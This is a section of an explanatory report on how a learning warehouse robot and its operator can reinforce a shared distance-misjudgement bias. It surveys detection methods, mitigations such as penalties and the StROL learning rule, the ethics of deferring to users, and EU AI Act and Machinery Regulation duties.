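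An average would hide the cases where the AI lowers performance. If the AI raised performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and lowered it by 110% in the tenth, the average would still be a 43% gain. The developers therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly. They also found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes, so a warehouse could not safely test only its most experienced operators.

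Joint activity testing can reveal a shared bias if the tester keeps the operator's results from before the robot arrived. Suppose the operator left a 50 cm gap at that time, and a year later leaves 46 cm both alone and with the robot. Comparing only the current results would suggest that the robot makes no difference, so the tester needs the older result to see that the operator has changed.

The developers acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and they are building software to speed it up. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review, describes the wider set of methods, including monitoring of joint work, as promising but not yet definitive.

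### US defence guidance on team metrics

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) gives evaluators a framework for choosing what to measure. The Institute for Defense Analyses prepared the briefing for the US Defense Department's testing office, but it does not represent official policy. The framework groups measures into capability (what the team can do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what results). Evaluators apply these measures to the human, the machine and the team.

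According to the briefing, evaluators cannot identify a team's vulnerabilities from mission results alone. Either the person or the machine may perform poorly without harming the outcome because the other compensates. In the warehouse, an evaluator who counted only injuries and deliveries might record a perfect year while the gap shrank.

Some of the proposed team measures could make the loop look like good teamwork. One assesses whether the partners have compatible models of the world, and others cover cohesion and trust. A robot that had adopted its operator's 10 cm error would probably score well on all three. The framework also includes measures of accuracy and of how well the team makes decisions, which would reveal the error if the evaluator judged them against the 60 cm rule. The subjects Wojton and colleagues list for future work include longer time scales and machines that learn.

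### Monitoring against a fixed reference

Once the robot is in use, a drift monitor can compare its measured gaps with the 60 cm rule. A common method, the cumulative sum, adds up small departures that would be too small to notice one at a time. If *S* is the running total in centimetres, each day's update could be

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + today's average shortfall − 1)

The monitor ignores shortfalls of up to 1 cm and raises an alarm when the running total, *S*, reaches 5. Suppose the robot's average shortfall grows by 0.1 cm a day. If there is no random error, *S* starts to rise on day 11 and triggers the alarm on day 20, when the robot is only 2 cm short. Without the alarm, the shortfall would reach the site's 12 cm limit on day 120.

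The same monitor fails if its reference moves. If it compares each day with the average of the previous seven, the difference is always 0.4 cm. This is less than the 1 cm it ignores, so it never raises an alarm, however close the robot gets to people.

The monitor also needs its own sensor. If it used the camera image that makes gaps look 10 cm wider, it would record a 50 cm gap as 60 cm. A laser scanner that measures the distance directly would avoid this error, as long as somebody checks it against a tape measure.

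A fixed reference can reveal a shared bias without a model of the operator. It doesn't identify the cause, because the gap could also shrink after a brake fault or a change to the aisles.

### A frozen copy of the original robot

To separate learning from other causes, the maker can keep a copy of the robot's software as it was on delivery. The copy receives the same sensor data as the working robot and calculates what it would do, but does not drive. The maker then compares the gaps the two plan to leave. If the working robot plans to leave 51 cm and the copy 59 cm for the same pedestrian, the 8 cm difference comes from what the robot has learned or from software updates since delivery.

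Comparing both plans for the same scene also removes most of the variation between aisles and pedestrians. If the differences between the plans have a standard deviation of 3 cm, an assessor needs about 20 passes to detect an average change of 2 cm, instead of about 880 a month for an operator steering alone.

The copy must include the original memory and user profile as well as the model, because a current profile could bring the learned habit into the copy. It must also plan from the start of each encounter. If it starts planning after the working robot has already moved close to someone, it may have no way to leave 60 cm of space.

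Comparing the robot with a frozen copy can reveal a bias learned since delivery, but not one the robot had from the start, for example from pooled records of other operators. The comparison also doesn't show whether a change is harmful or useful. If the site widens its aisles and the robot learns to leave 70 cm, it will differ more from the copy even though it has become safer. An assessor therefore still needs the 60 cm rule to interpret the result.

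### Unaided trials of the operator

The operator has to steer alone from time to time, preferably through the same simulated scenes, because neither the drift monitor nor the frozen copy can show whether the operator has changed. The tester compares the gaps with the 60 cm rule and with the operator's results from before the robot arrived.

Comparing both the average and the spread with earlier measurements helps distinguish a change in bias from a loss of skill. Suppose an operator's gaps averaged 50 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm before delivery. If the average later falls to 46 cm with the same spread, that suggests a stronger bias, possibly learned from the robot. If the average stays at 50 cm but the standard deviation rises to 8 cm, that suggests a loss of skill.

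Testing people without the machine has already revealed changes in their performance in other fields, for example among Vicente and Matute's participants and the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study. Asking people to judge their own performance is a poor substitute. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, cited by AI Frontiers, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

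The trials have drawbacks too. Operators may steer more carefully when they know someone is measuring them, which would hide a careless habit but probably not a misjudgement they are unaware of. Frequent trials also give them practice, which may slow the loss of skill that the trials are meant to detect.

### Why falling override rates are ambiguous

Override logs are easy to collect because many systems can record joystick use automatically. The logs show whether the operator intervened on each pass, and the usual measure is the share of passes with an override. A falling share can mean that the robot is improving, as managers may assume, or that it has learned the operator's error.

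Suppose the difference between the robot's gap and the gap the operator wants has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The operator overrides whenever the difference exceeds 8 cm in either direction. Three quite different changes then reduce the override rate from 66% to 11%:

| Situation | Robot's average gap | Gap the operator wants | Passes the operator watches | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
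| On delivery | 60 cm | 50 cm | All | 66% |
| The operator has learned the rule | 60 cm | 60 cm | All | 11% |
| The robot has learned the error | 50 cm | 50 cm | All | 11% |
| The operator has stopped watching most passes | 60 cm | 50 cm | One in six | 11% |

A log that also recorded the direction of each override could separate these cases. If the operator has stopped watching, nearly all the remaining overrides still move the robot closer to people. If the operator and robot agree, about half move it closer and half move it farther away. In that case, only the measured gap shows whether they agree on 60 cm or 50 cm.

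Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. In a simulator, a tester could add a few passes that are clearly too close, such as 40 cm, and count how many the operator corrects. An operator who corrects all of them is paying attention but may still accept 50 cm, so the tester should also include passes only slightly closer than the rule allows.

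### The 2021 resilience assurance model

*Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) proposes connecting assessment before use with monitoring during use. Engineers first analyse which functions a robot needs for each task and under what conditions it can perform them. When the robot starts work, it issues digital certificates based on this analysis, its current state and the conditions it expects. Sensors and machine learning then check whether the certificates still hold. If they do not, the system warns its users and sends data back to the designers, and it can also adjust the robot's control.

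One example is a family that buys an autonomous car to take a child to school. The parents need to know that the car is safe today and that the arrangement will work for the whole school year. A certificate issued on the first day cannot guarantee that it will keep working, because parts wear out and software updates can connect parts that used to be independent.

For the warehouse, a certificate might state that the robot leaves at least 60 cm when its lens is clean and an aisle has up to ten pedestrians. If the certificate also covered what the robot has learned from its operator, each update would require a new check. However, the proposal allows the system to revise the expected range of operating conditions from what it learns in use. This is sensible for the number of pedestrians, but if the system revised the required gap in the same way, the certificate would remain valid even after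 the robot had learned to leave only 50 cm.

The model is a concept. Campean and colleagues leave developing and validating the certificates to future research, so there is no evidence yet of how well the certificates would detect a fault or a shared bias.

### Which tools detect which failures

None of the trials described here tested these tools on a physical robot that learned from its operator. Costen and colleagues built controllers that adapt to the operator by changing who is in control, but not by changing how the robot drives. The table lists the closest trial for each tool.

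| Tool | Failures it can detect | Can it reveal a slowly growing shared bias? | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Unsafe control actions and missing feedback | As a possibility, if the diagram includes learning | None described here |
| FRAM | Harmful combinations of normal variation | As a possibility, without its size | None described here |
| Tracing of interaction failures | Misunderstanding, misuse and disuse of a machine | Partly, since analysis over time is still to come | Invented air traffic case (Larwood and colleagues) |
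| Simulated operator | Copying and enlargement of a known bias | Yes, if the program responds realistically to the robot | Programs playing a computer game (Costen and colleagues) |
| Probabilistic model checking | Rare or delayed breaches of a requirement | Yes, if the model lets both partners change | Related planning method on a simulated drone (Costen and colleagues) |
| Human-in-the-loop simulator | Poor responses to faults and attacks | Yes, with retraining and enough sessions | Drone pilots under simulated cyberattack (SERC) |
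| Joint activity testing | Collapse on hard cases or when the machine is wrong | Yes, if the tester keeps the operator's original results | Nurses with a decision aid (AI Frontiers) |
| Monitor with a fixed reference | Any lasting departure from the rule | Yes, but not its cause | Drift detectors on recorded household tasks (Zuniga and colleagues) |
| Frozen copy | Changes in the robot since delivery | The robot's part only | None described here |
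| Unaided trials | Learned bias and loss of skill in the operator | The operator's part only | Tissue samples and colonoscopy |
| Override log | Open disagreement between operator and robot | No, unless it includes measured gaps | Proposed by Larwood and colleagues, not tested |
| Resilience certificates | Conditions outside those the engineers analysed | Only if the required gap stays fixed | Concept only (Campean and colleagues) |

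## Ways to weaken the loop, and what they cost

A drift monitor's alarm does not weaken the loop. In the small warehouse model, the loop's strength is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how much the robot amplifies the operator's error and *w* is how strongly the robot influences the operator. Engineers can lower *a* by changing how the robot learns. Supervisors can lower *w*, or the operator's original bias *b*, by changing how the operator works. Each measure has a drawback, often a loss of the personalisation that made a learning robot attractive.

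### Freezing and reviewing updates

The simplest measure is to stop the robot from learning once it is delivered. It then keeps aiming for 60 cm. In the model with *w* = 0.5, the operator ends up 5 cm short instead of 10, because the operator keeps seeing the robot aim for the right distance. The maker has to freeze the stored user profile as well as the robot's own model, or the operator's habits can still influence the robot.

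A frozen robot doesn't adapt to anyone, so the operator has more to do. In the earlier override example, the operator intervened on 66% of passes with a new robot and on 11% once the robot had learned the operator's error. With a frozen robot, the rate stays high until the operator changes. The operator also has to repeat every useful correction, such as slowing the robot at a particular blind corner.

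A compromise is to let the robot learn but have an engineer test each update on a fixed set of simulated scenes before release. The engineer should compare each update with the version that passed the acceptance test. Suppose each update narrows the gap by 0.9 cm and the engineer rejects any change above 1 cm. If the engineer compared each update only with the one before it, twelve in a row would pass and the gap would shrink by 10.8 cm. The second update would fail if it were compared with the version that passed the acceptance test.

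Review takes staff time and delays good updates along with bad ones. Andriella and colleagues imagine a robot that gives memory exercises to older people with mild cognitive impairment. Therapists periodically review what the robot has inferred about each person, and users can choose other exercises or switch adaptation off. Andriella and colleagues also warn that such human involvement slows a system down and is hard to extend to many users, and that people's feedback can be contradictory.

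### Limits and penalties

A limit sets a value that the robot may not learn past, whatever its operator does. If the warehouse robot may never aim for less than 57 cm, even the runaway loop stops at a shortfall of 3 cm. But this restricts only the robot's own plan. If the controller averages a robot aiming for 57 cm with an operator steering for 50 cm, the pedestrian gets 53.5 cm, so the limit has to apply to the combined command to protect the pedestrian. The robot will then sometimes stop and wait in an aisle too narrow for the required gap, which slows deliveries. A limit also covers only what the designer thought to measure, so a limit on distance doesn't restrict speed.

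A penalty is softer. The robot still learns from the operator, but loses points for moving away from its tested behaviour. If the operator's driving suggests a gap *g*, the robot chooses the gap *x* that minimises

(*x* − *g*)² + *λ*(*x* − 60)²

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is *x* = (*g* + 60*λ*)/(1 + *λ*), so with *λ* = 1 the robot goes halfway. In the loop model, this divides the amplification *a* by 1 + *λ*. The table uses *a* = 1.2, as before. Its last column shows the cost for a faithful copier (*a* = 1) whose operator has a legitimate preference for 70 cm and sticks to it.

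| Penalty weight *λ* | Robot's final shortfall, *w* = 0.5 | Robot's final shortfall, *w* = 0.9 | Gap learned from an operator who wants 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 cm | No limit | 70 cm |
| 0.25 | 9.2 cm | 7.1 cm | 68 cm |
| 1 | 4.3 cm | 1.3 cm | 65 cm |

Even a light penalty stops the runaway. With a penalty, the more suggestible operator (*w* = 0.9) ends up with the better robot, because the robot stays close to 60 cm and the operator follows it.

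The designer could penalise only gaps below 60 cm, which would not affect the preference for 70 cm. This works when everyone knows which direction is dangerous. The dangerous direction is less clear for waiting time at a blind corner, since a robot that waits too long may tempt people to step out in front of it.

### Several teachers and fresh evidence

Training the robot on several operators helps most when their errors have different causes, because pooling keeps whatever error they share. Suppose all the operators use cameras that make gaps look 8 cm wider. If half of them get an accurate distance display and all contribute equally, the pooled robot falls 4 cm short instead of 8. Similarly, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) argue in *From Learning to Relearning* that a shopping guide robot that learns from demonstrations in a single city may serve people badly elsewhere. Using several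 teachers again reduces personalisation, because each operator gets a robot fitted to the average.

A robot can also keep testing what it has learned about its user. Andriella and colleagues recommend that it occasionally try an alternative or ask a question, so that it can get evidence against an outdated profile. They add that surprises can distress some users, including autistic children, and that the robot should introduce novelty to them gradually and with a carer's help. Near pedestrians, a robot would have to limit the alternatives it tries to wider gaps.

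Another option is to let old records fade, but this mainly affects speed. In the loop model, forgetting raises the learning speed *s* but doesn't change the resting point. It helps after a training course has removed the operator's bias. A robot that keeps only its latest records (*s* = 1) then brings a 15 cm shortfall below 1 cm in six updates instead of 13, though it would also pick up a new error faster.

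### StROL: a learning rule for imperfect teachers

Some researchers change the learning rule so that it tolerates bad input. In *StROL* (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning), Mehta, Meng and colleagues studied robots that learn a person's preferences from physical corrections during a task. Someone who wants a robot arm to carry a cup further from a pitcher may push too hard. The robot then overreacts, the person pushes back, and the arm can swing between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

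The method treats learning as a control problem. The robot holds an estimate of what the person wants and shifts it after every correction. If the remaining error is *e* and the shift is *s*, the estimate improves only when

*s*² − 2*es* < 0

For a positive error, this means that *s* must lie between 0 and 2*e*. Suppose a robot thinks its operator wants 60 cm, but the operator wants 70, so *e* is 10. A shift of 8 cm leaves an error of 2. A shift of 15 cm overshoots but still leaves only 5. A shift of 25 cm makes the estimate worse than before, as does any shift in the wrong direction. StROL tries to make as many human corrections as possible produce a shift inside the safe range:

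1. The designer supplies an ordinary learning rule, a list of preferences that people are likely to have (the prior), and a model of how people's corrections go wrong.
2. A computer draws preferences from the prior, works out the correction an ideal teacher would give for each, and distorts it according to the model of human error.
3. A neural network trains on these invented examples. It learns a term to add to the ordinary rule, so that more of the distorted corrections satisfy the condition above. The added term can never be larger than the original rule's own shift.
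4. The robot uses the combined rule with real people, without further training of the network.

Twelve people tested StROL against two earlier rules on a real robot arm that carried a cup across a table. In three tasks, they pushed the arm to teach it preferences such as staying low and keeping away from the pitcher. One of the earlier rules changes a single preference at a time, and the other ignores corrections that fit none of the preferences the robot knows about. With StROL, participants spent significantly less time correcting the arm, and its final path was significantly closer to the ideal. They also found the arm more intuitive to teach. With the earlier rules, some people corrected the arm for a long time to little effect, and others gave up after a few pushes.

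Evidence from a physical robot is rare on this subject, but this study concerns clumsy teaching more than bias. Its network was trained on the assumption that errors were random, with no consistent bias. The robot demonstrated the ideal motion before each task, so participants knew what to teach. It also kept nothing it had learned between trials, so no loop could build up.

Simulations included a consistent bias half the size of the largest possible action, along with equally heavy noise. StROL still did better than the other methods with a simulated arm, but in a simulated driving task it was not significantly better than most of them. When the prior was wrong, it did about as well as the earlier rules.

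For the warehouse, the prior matters most, because the designer in effect sets the reference by choosing it. StROL is designed to learn what the person wants and has no other standard. If the prior includes only 60 cm and 75 cm as operators' preferences, the robot will tend to treat a push towards 50 cm as an imprecise request for 60 cm. If the prior includes 50 cm, StROL may just help the robot learn 50 cm sooner.

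Mehta, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that if the added term is too strong, people can't teach the robot anything the prior left out. They suggest that a future version could estimate how good a teacher each person is and intervene less with good teachers. But the warehouse operator is very consistent, and a robot could easily mistake that consistency for skill.

### Detecting and penalising unfair treatment

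In other research, robots check their own behaviour for bias. Hurtado and colleagues proposed an early version for robots that move among people. The robot first learns to navigate from human demonstrations and social rules. Once in use, it logs its decisions, including its distance from each person, and software clusters similar episodes. If a cluster is strongly associated with a protected characteristic such as age, gender or disability, the system raises an alarm or lowers the robot's reward, and the robot relearns.

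The paper's main example is an earlier navigation model that set people's personal space partly by gender. Its rules never allowed the robot to come near women, and further learning could not change that. A guide robot using this model might stay so far from a woman that it lost her on the way. The paper uses hypothetical cases like this to show what relearning could correct.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*, tested a related idea in a simulated restaurant. They argued that earlier methods, including relearning, took too little account of how people experience the robot, so they asked 24 volunteers to judge its behaviour and built a bias detector from the answers. The detector measures how differently the robot treats groups of customers in four respects: ignoring them, responding late, responding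 from an unsuitable distance, and coming dangerously close. During training, the robot loses reward when the detector finds bias.

The average bias score fell with both learning algorithms the researchers tried, from 0.104 to 0.082 with one and from 0.093 to 0.066 with the other. But with the first algorithm, the score for dangerous closeness nearly doubled, from 0.079 to 0.147, while the other three scores fell. The researchers had suggested penalising danger most heavily, but in the experiment they gave all four problems the same weight. A site that adopted such a method would need a separate limit on each kind of harm, because the average can fall even when one kind gets worse.

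Both methods would also miss the warehouse error, because they compare groups only with each other. Zhu and colleagues count anything under 50 cm as dangerously close, but a robot that passed everyone at 45 cm would get a perfect score for danger because it treated all groups alike. The approach helps against the loop only if it penalizes deviation from the 60 cm rule as well as differences between people.

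Andriella and colleagues still listed how to find and reduce bias over time as an open question for robots in long-term use. They also noted that bias can enter earlier, because the software that detects faces, gaze or speech may work worse for some groups.

### Measures for the operator

**Showing measurements.** A display could show the operator the measured gap after each pass, next to the 60 cm rule. If this reduced the operator's own bias from 10 cm to 4 cm, the loop that settles at a 15 cm shortfall would settle at 6 cm instead. The same reduction would only delay the runaway loop, because that loop's threshold doesn't depend on the size of the original bias.

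The closest evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot's dots experiment, in which people's own estimates improved after they repeatedly saw accurate answers. But information doesn't correct every error, as Protte and colleagues found with their drone pilots. Reading a number on a display also takes the operator's attention off the pedestrian. Showing the gap after the pass, or only when it falls below the rule's minimum, would reduce the distraction.

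The robot could also show operators what it has concluded about them, such as "prefers close passes," so that they can dispute it. Andriella and colleagues argue that telling people which data a robot collects is not enough if they can't see what it infers.

**Asking for a judgement before advice.** At a blocked aisle, the robot could ask the operator which side looks wider before showing its own choice. This should stop the operator from copying the robot's answer, but not from learning its bias. In the faces experiment, people always answered first, and their answers still shifted towards the classifier's over 300 trials. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the classifier's answer first, so it doesn't show whether answering first reduced the effect.

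Asking the operator questions slows the robot's help. If each question takes five seconds and a shift has 200 passes, the robot loses about 17 minutes. Asking on one pass in ten would take less than two minutes and still give the supervisor a record of the operator's judgement. Near a moving pedestrian, there may be no time to ask.

Regular practice without the robot might keep the operator's skill from fading. The colonoscopy studies are compatible with this, but neither tested practice as a remedy.

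Practice is less effective against a learned bias. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, working alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. The warehouse operator would only rehearse the 50 cm gap by practising alone without feedback. Useful practice would have to show the operator the measured distance and take place in a simulator, where a pass at 50 cm harms nobody. Practice also takes the operator away from paid work, so someone else has to cover the shift.

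### When the operator is right

Every measure that holds the robot to the reference depends on the reference being good. Suppose the pickers start pulling trolleys that stick out 30 cm to the side, and the robot's scanner measures the distance to the person, not the trolley. The operator compensates by steering 90 cm from each picker, which leaves 60 cm from the trolley. A robot with a penalty weight of 1 learns only 75 cm, so it passes the trolley at 45 cm. A frozen robot learns nothing and passes the trolley at 30 cm. StROL might treat the operator's steering as an imprecise version of a preference it already has.

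In such a case, the operator's departure from the rule is the best safety information on the site. The operator's joystick correction should take effect at once, within the limits that protect people, but the robot should not learn from it until a safety engineer has decided whether the rule or the operator is wrong. If the operator is right, the engineer changes the rule for every robot. Until then, the operator has to repeat the correction on every pass.

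### Who decides what counts as bias

One view is that an assistive device should follow its user, who lives with the results and usually knows more about their own life than the designer does. A device that keeps overruling its user treats a different way of living as an error. Andriella and colleagues warn that repeatedly putting a person's inferred needs ahead of their stated wishes can create a paternalistic relationship, in which the person feels controlled and may lose confidence and skill. They add that respecting a suboptimal wish can strengthen trust.

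The opposing view is that this is acceptable only within limits. Other people may bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hurtado and colleagues argue that a robot's decisions should never harm people, and that copying human behaviour doesn't guarantee fair behaviour. A user's choice in the moment may also conflict with what they want on reflection. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a robot that must decide whether to let someone with diabetes eat many popsicles. They want users, specialists and ethicists to settle such cases together beforehand, and don't prescribe an answer themselves.

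A wheelchair user whose chair normally leaves 8 cm on each side of a doorway might prefer 3 cm, because it lets them take doorways at an angle without stopping, and accept that they will sometimes scrape a hand. The risk is small and falls on the user, so the chair should learn the 3 cm margin rather than treat it as a bias and impose the designer's caution on the user.

The answer changes if the user leaves a 3 cm gap but believes it is 8 cm, because the chair would then be learning a misjudgement. Telling the user the true distance would serve their own aim. If they know the distance and still choose 3 cm, the 3 cm margin is a preference. The answer also changes in a crowded corridor, where the chair might hit someone else's foot. A chair could learn the user's margin for door frames and keep a fixed one for people.

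Considered aims are more difficult. Suppose the user has said that they want to keep up their steering skill, but lets the chair do everything on tired evenings. If the chair sometimes left the steering to them, it would be following their own plan. But if it inferred that aim without asking and then withheld help, it would be paternalistic in the way that proponents of the first view fear. To be defensible, withholding help must rely on aims the user has stated and can withdraw at any time.

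The warehouse operator has a much weaker claim. The robot isn't an aid to the operator's own life, and the people who get 50 cm instead of 60 cm had no say in it. Sincerely believing that 50 cm is enough doesn't entitle the operator to expose others to the risk. The operator still deserves a hearing, because the rule may be wrong, as it was with the trolleys. That hearing should take place in the site's safety review, where the pedestrians can also take part.

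The two cases are easy to separate because one person mostly risks their own hands and the other puts strangers at risk. Many homes fall in between, because a care robot may serve one resident while moving among relatives and visitors. Andriella and colleagues leave open how much control those bystanders should have over the robot.

### Duties under EU law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loop with suitable mitigation measures. The same paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people.

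The wording fits a robot that trains on its own passes. It could plausibly also apply to a loop that runs through a person, if the robot's close passes change how the operator drives and the robot then learns from that driving. But it does not cover measuring the operator or set a numerical limit on bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, where the data a system meets in use no longer resemble its training data. That reading emphasizes the machine's data more than the person.

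A maker could avoid the specific duty on feedback loops by stopping the robot's learning before sale. The paragraph doesn't settle whether a robot with a frozen model but a growing user profile "continues to learn."

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias (paragraph 4(b), in the text on activeMind.legal). It emphasizes systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes a diagnostic aid better than a robot that acts by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues in its abstract that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness may also not be enough, since noticing the AI's mistakes did little to help Vicente and Matute's participants.

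Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A of the Act apply from 2 August 2028. The Act originally set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

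Robots that count as machinery may be regulated differently. In May 2026, when the Omnibus was still a provisional agreement, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that machinery would move from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which would make machinery law the main framework. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final regulation amends the Machinery Regulation, but a maker should check the amended texts before assuming that Articles 14 and 15 apply directly to a warehouse robot.

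As adopted, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires the risk assessment for a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to include hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The duty to foresee hazards is probably the most relevant to the warehouse robot, because a maker who lets a robot learn from its operator can foresee that some operators will drive too close. The duty to allow correction helps less, since the person making the corrections may be the source of the error.
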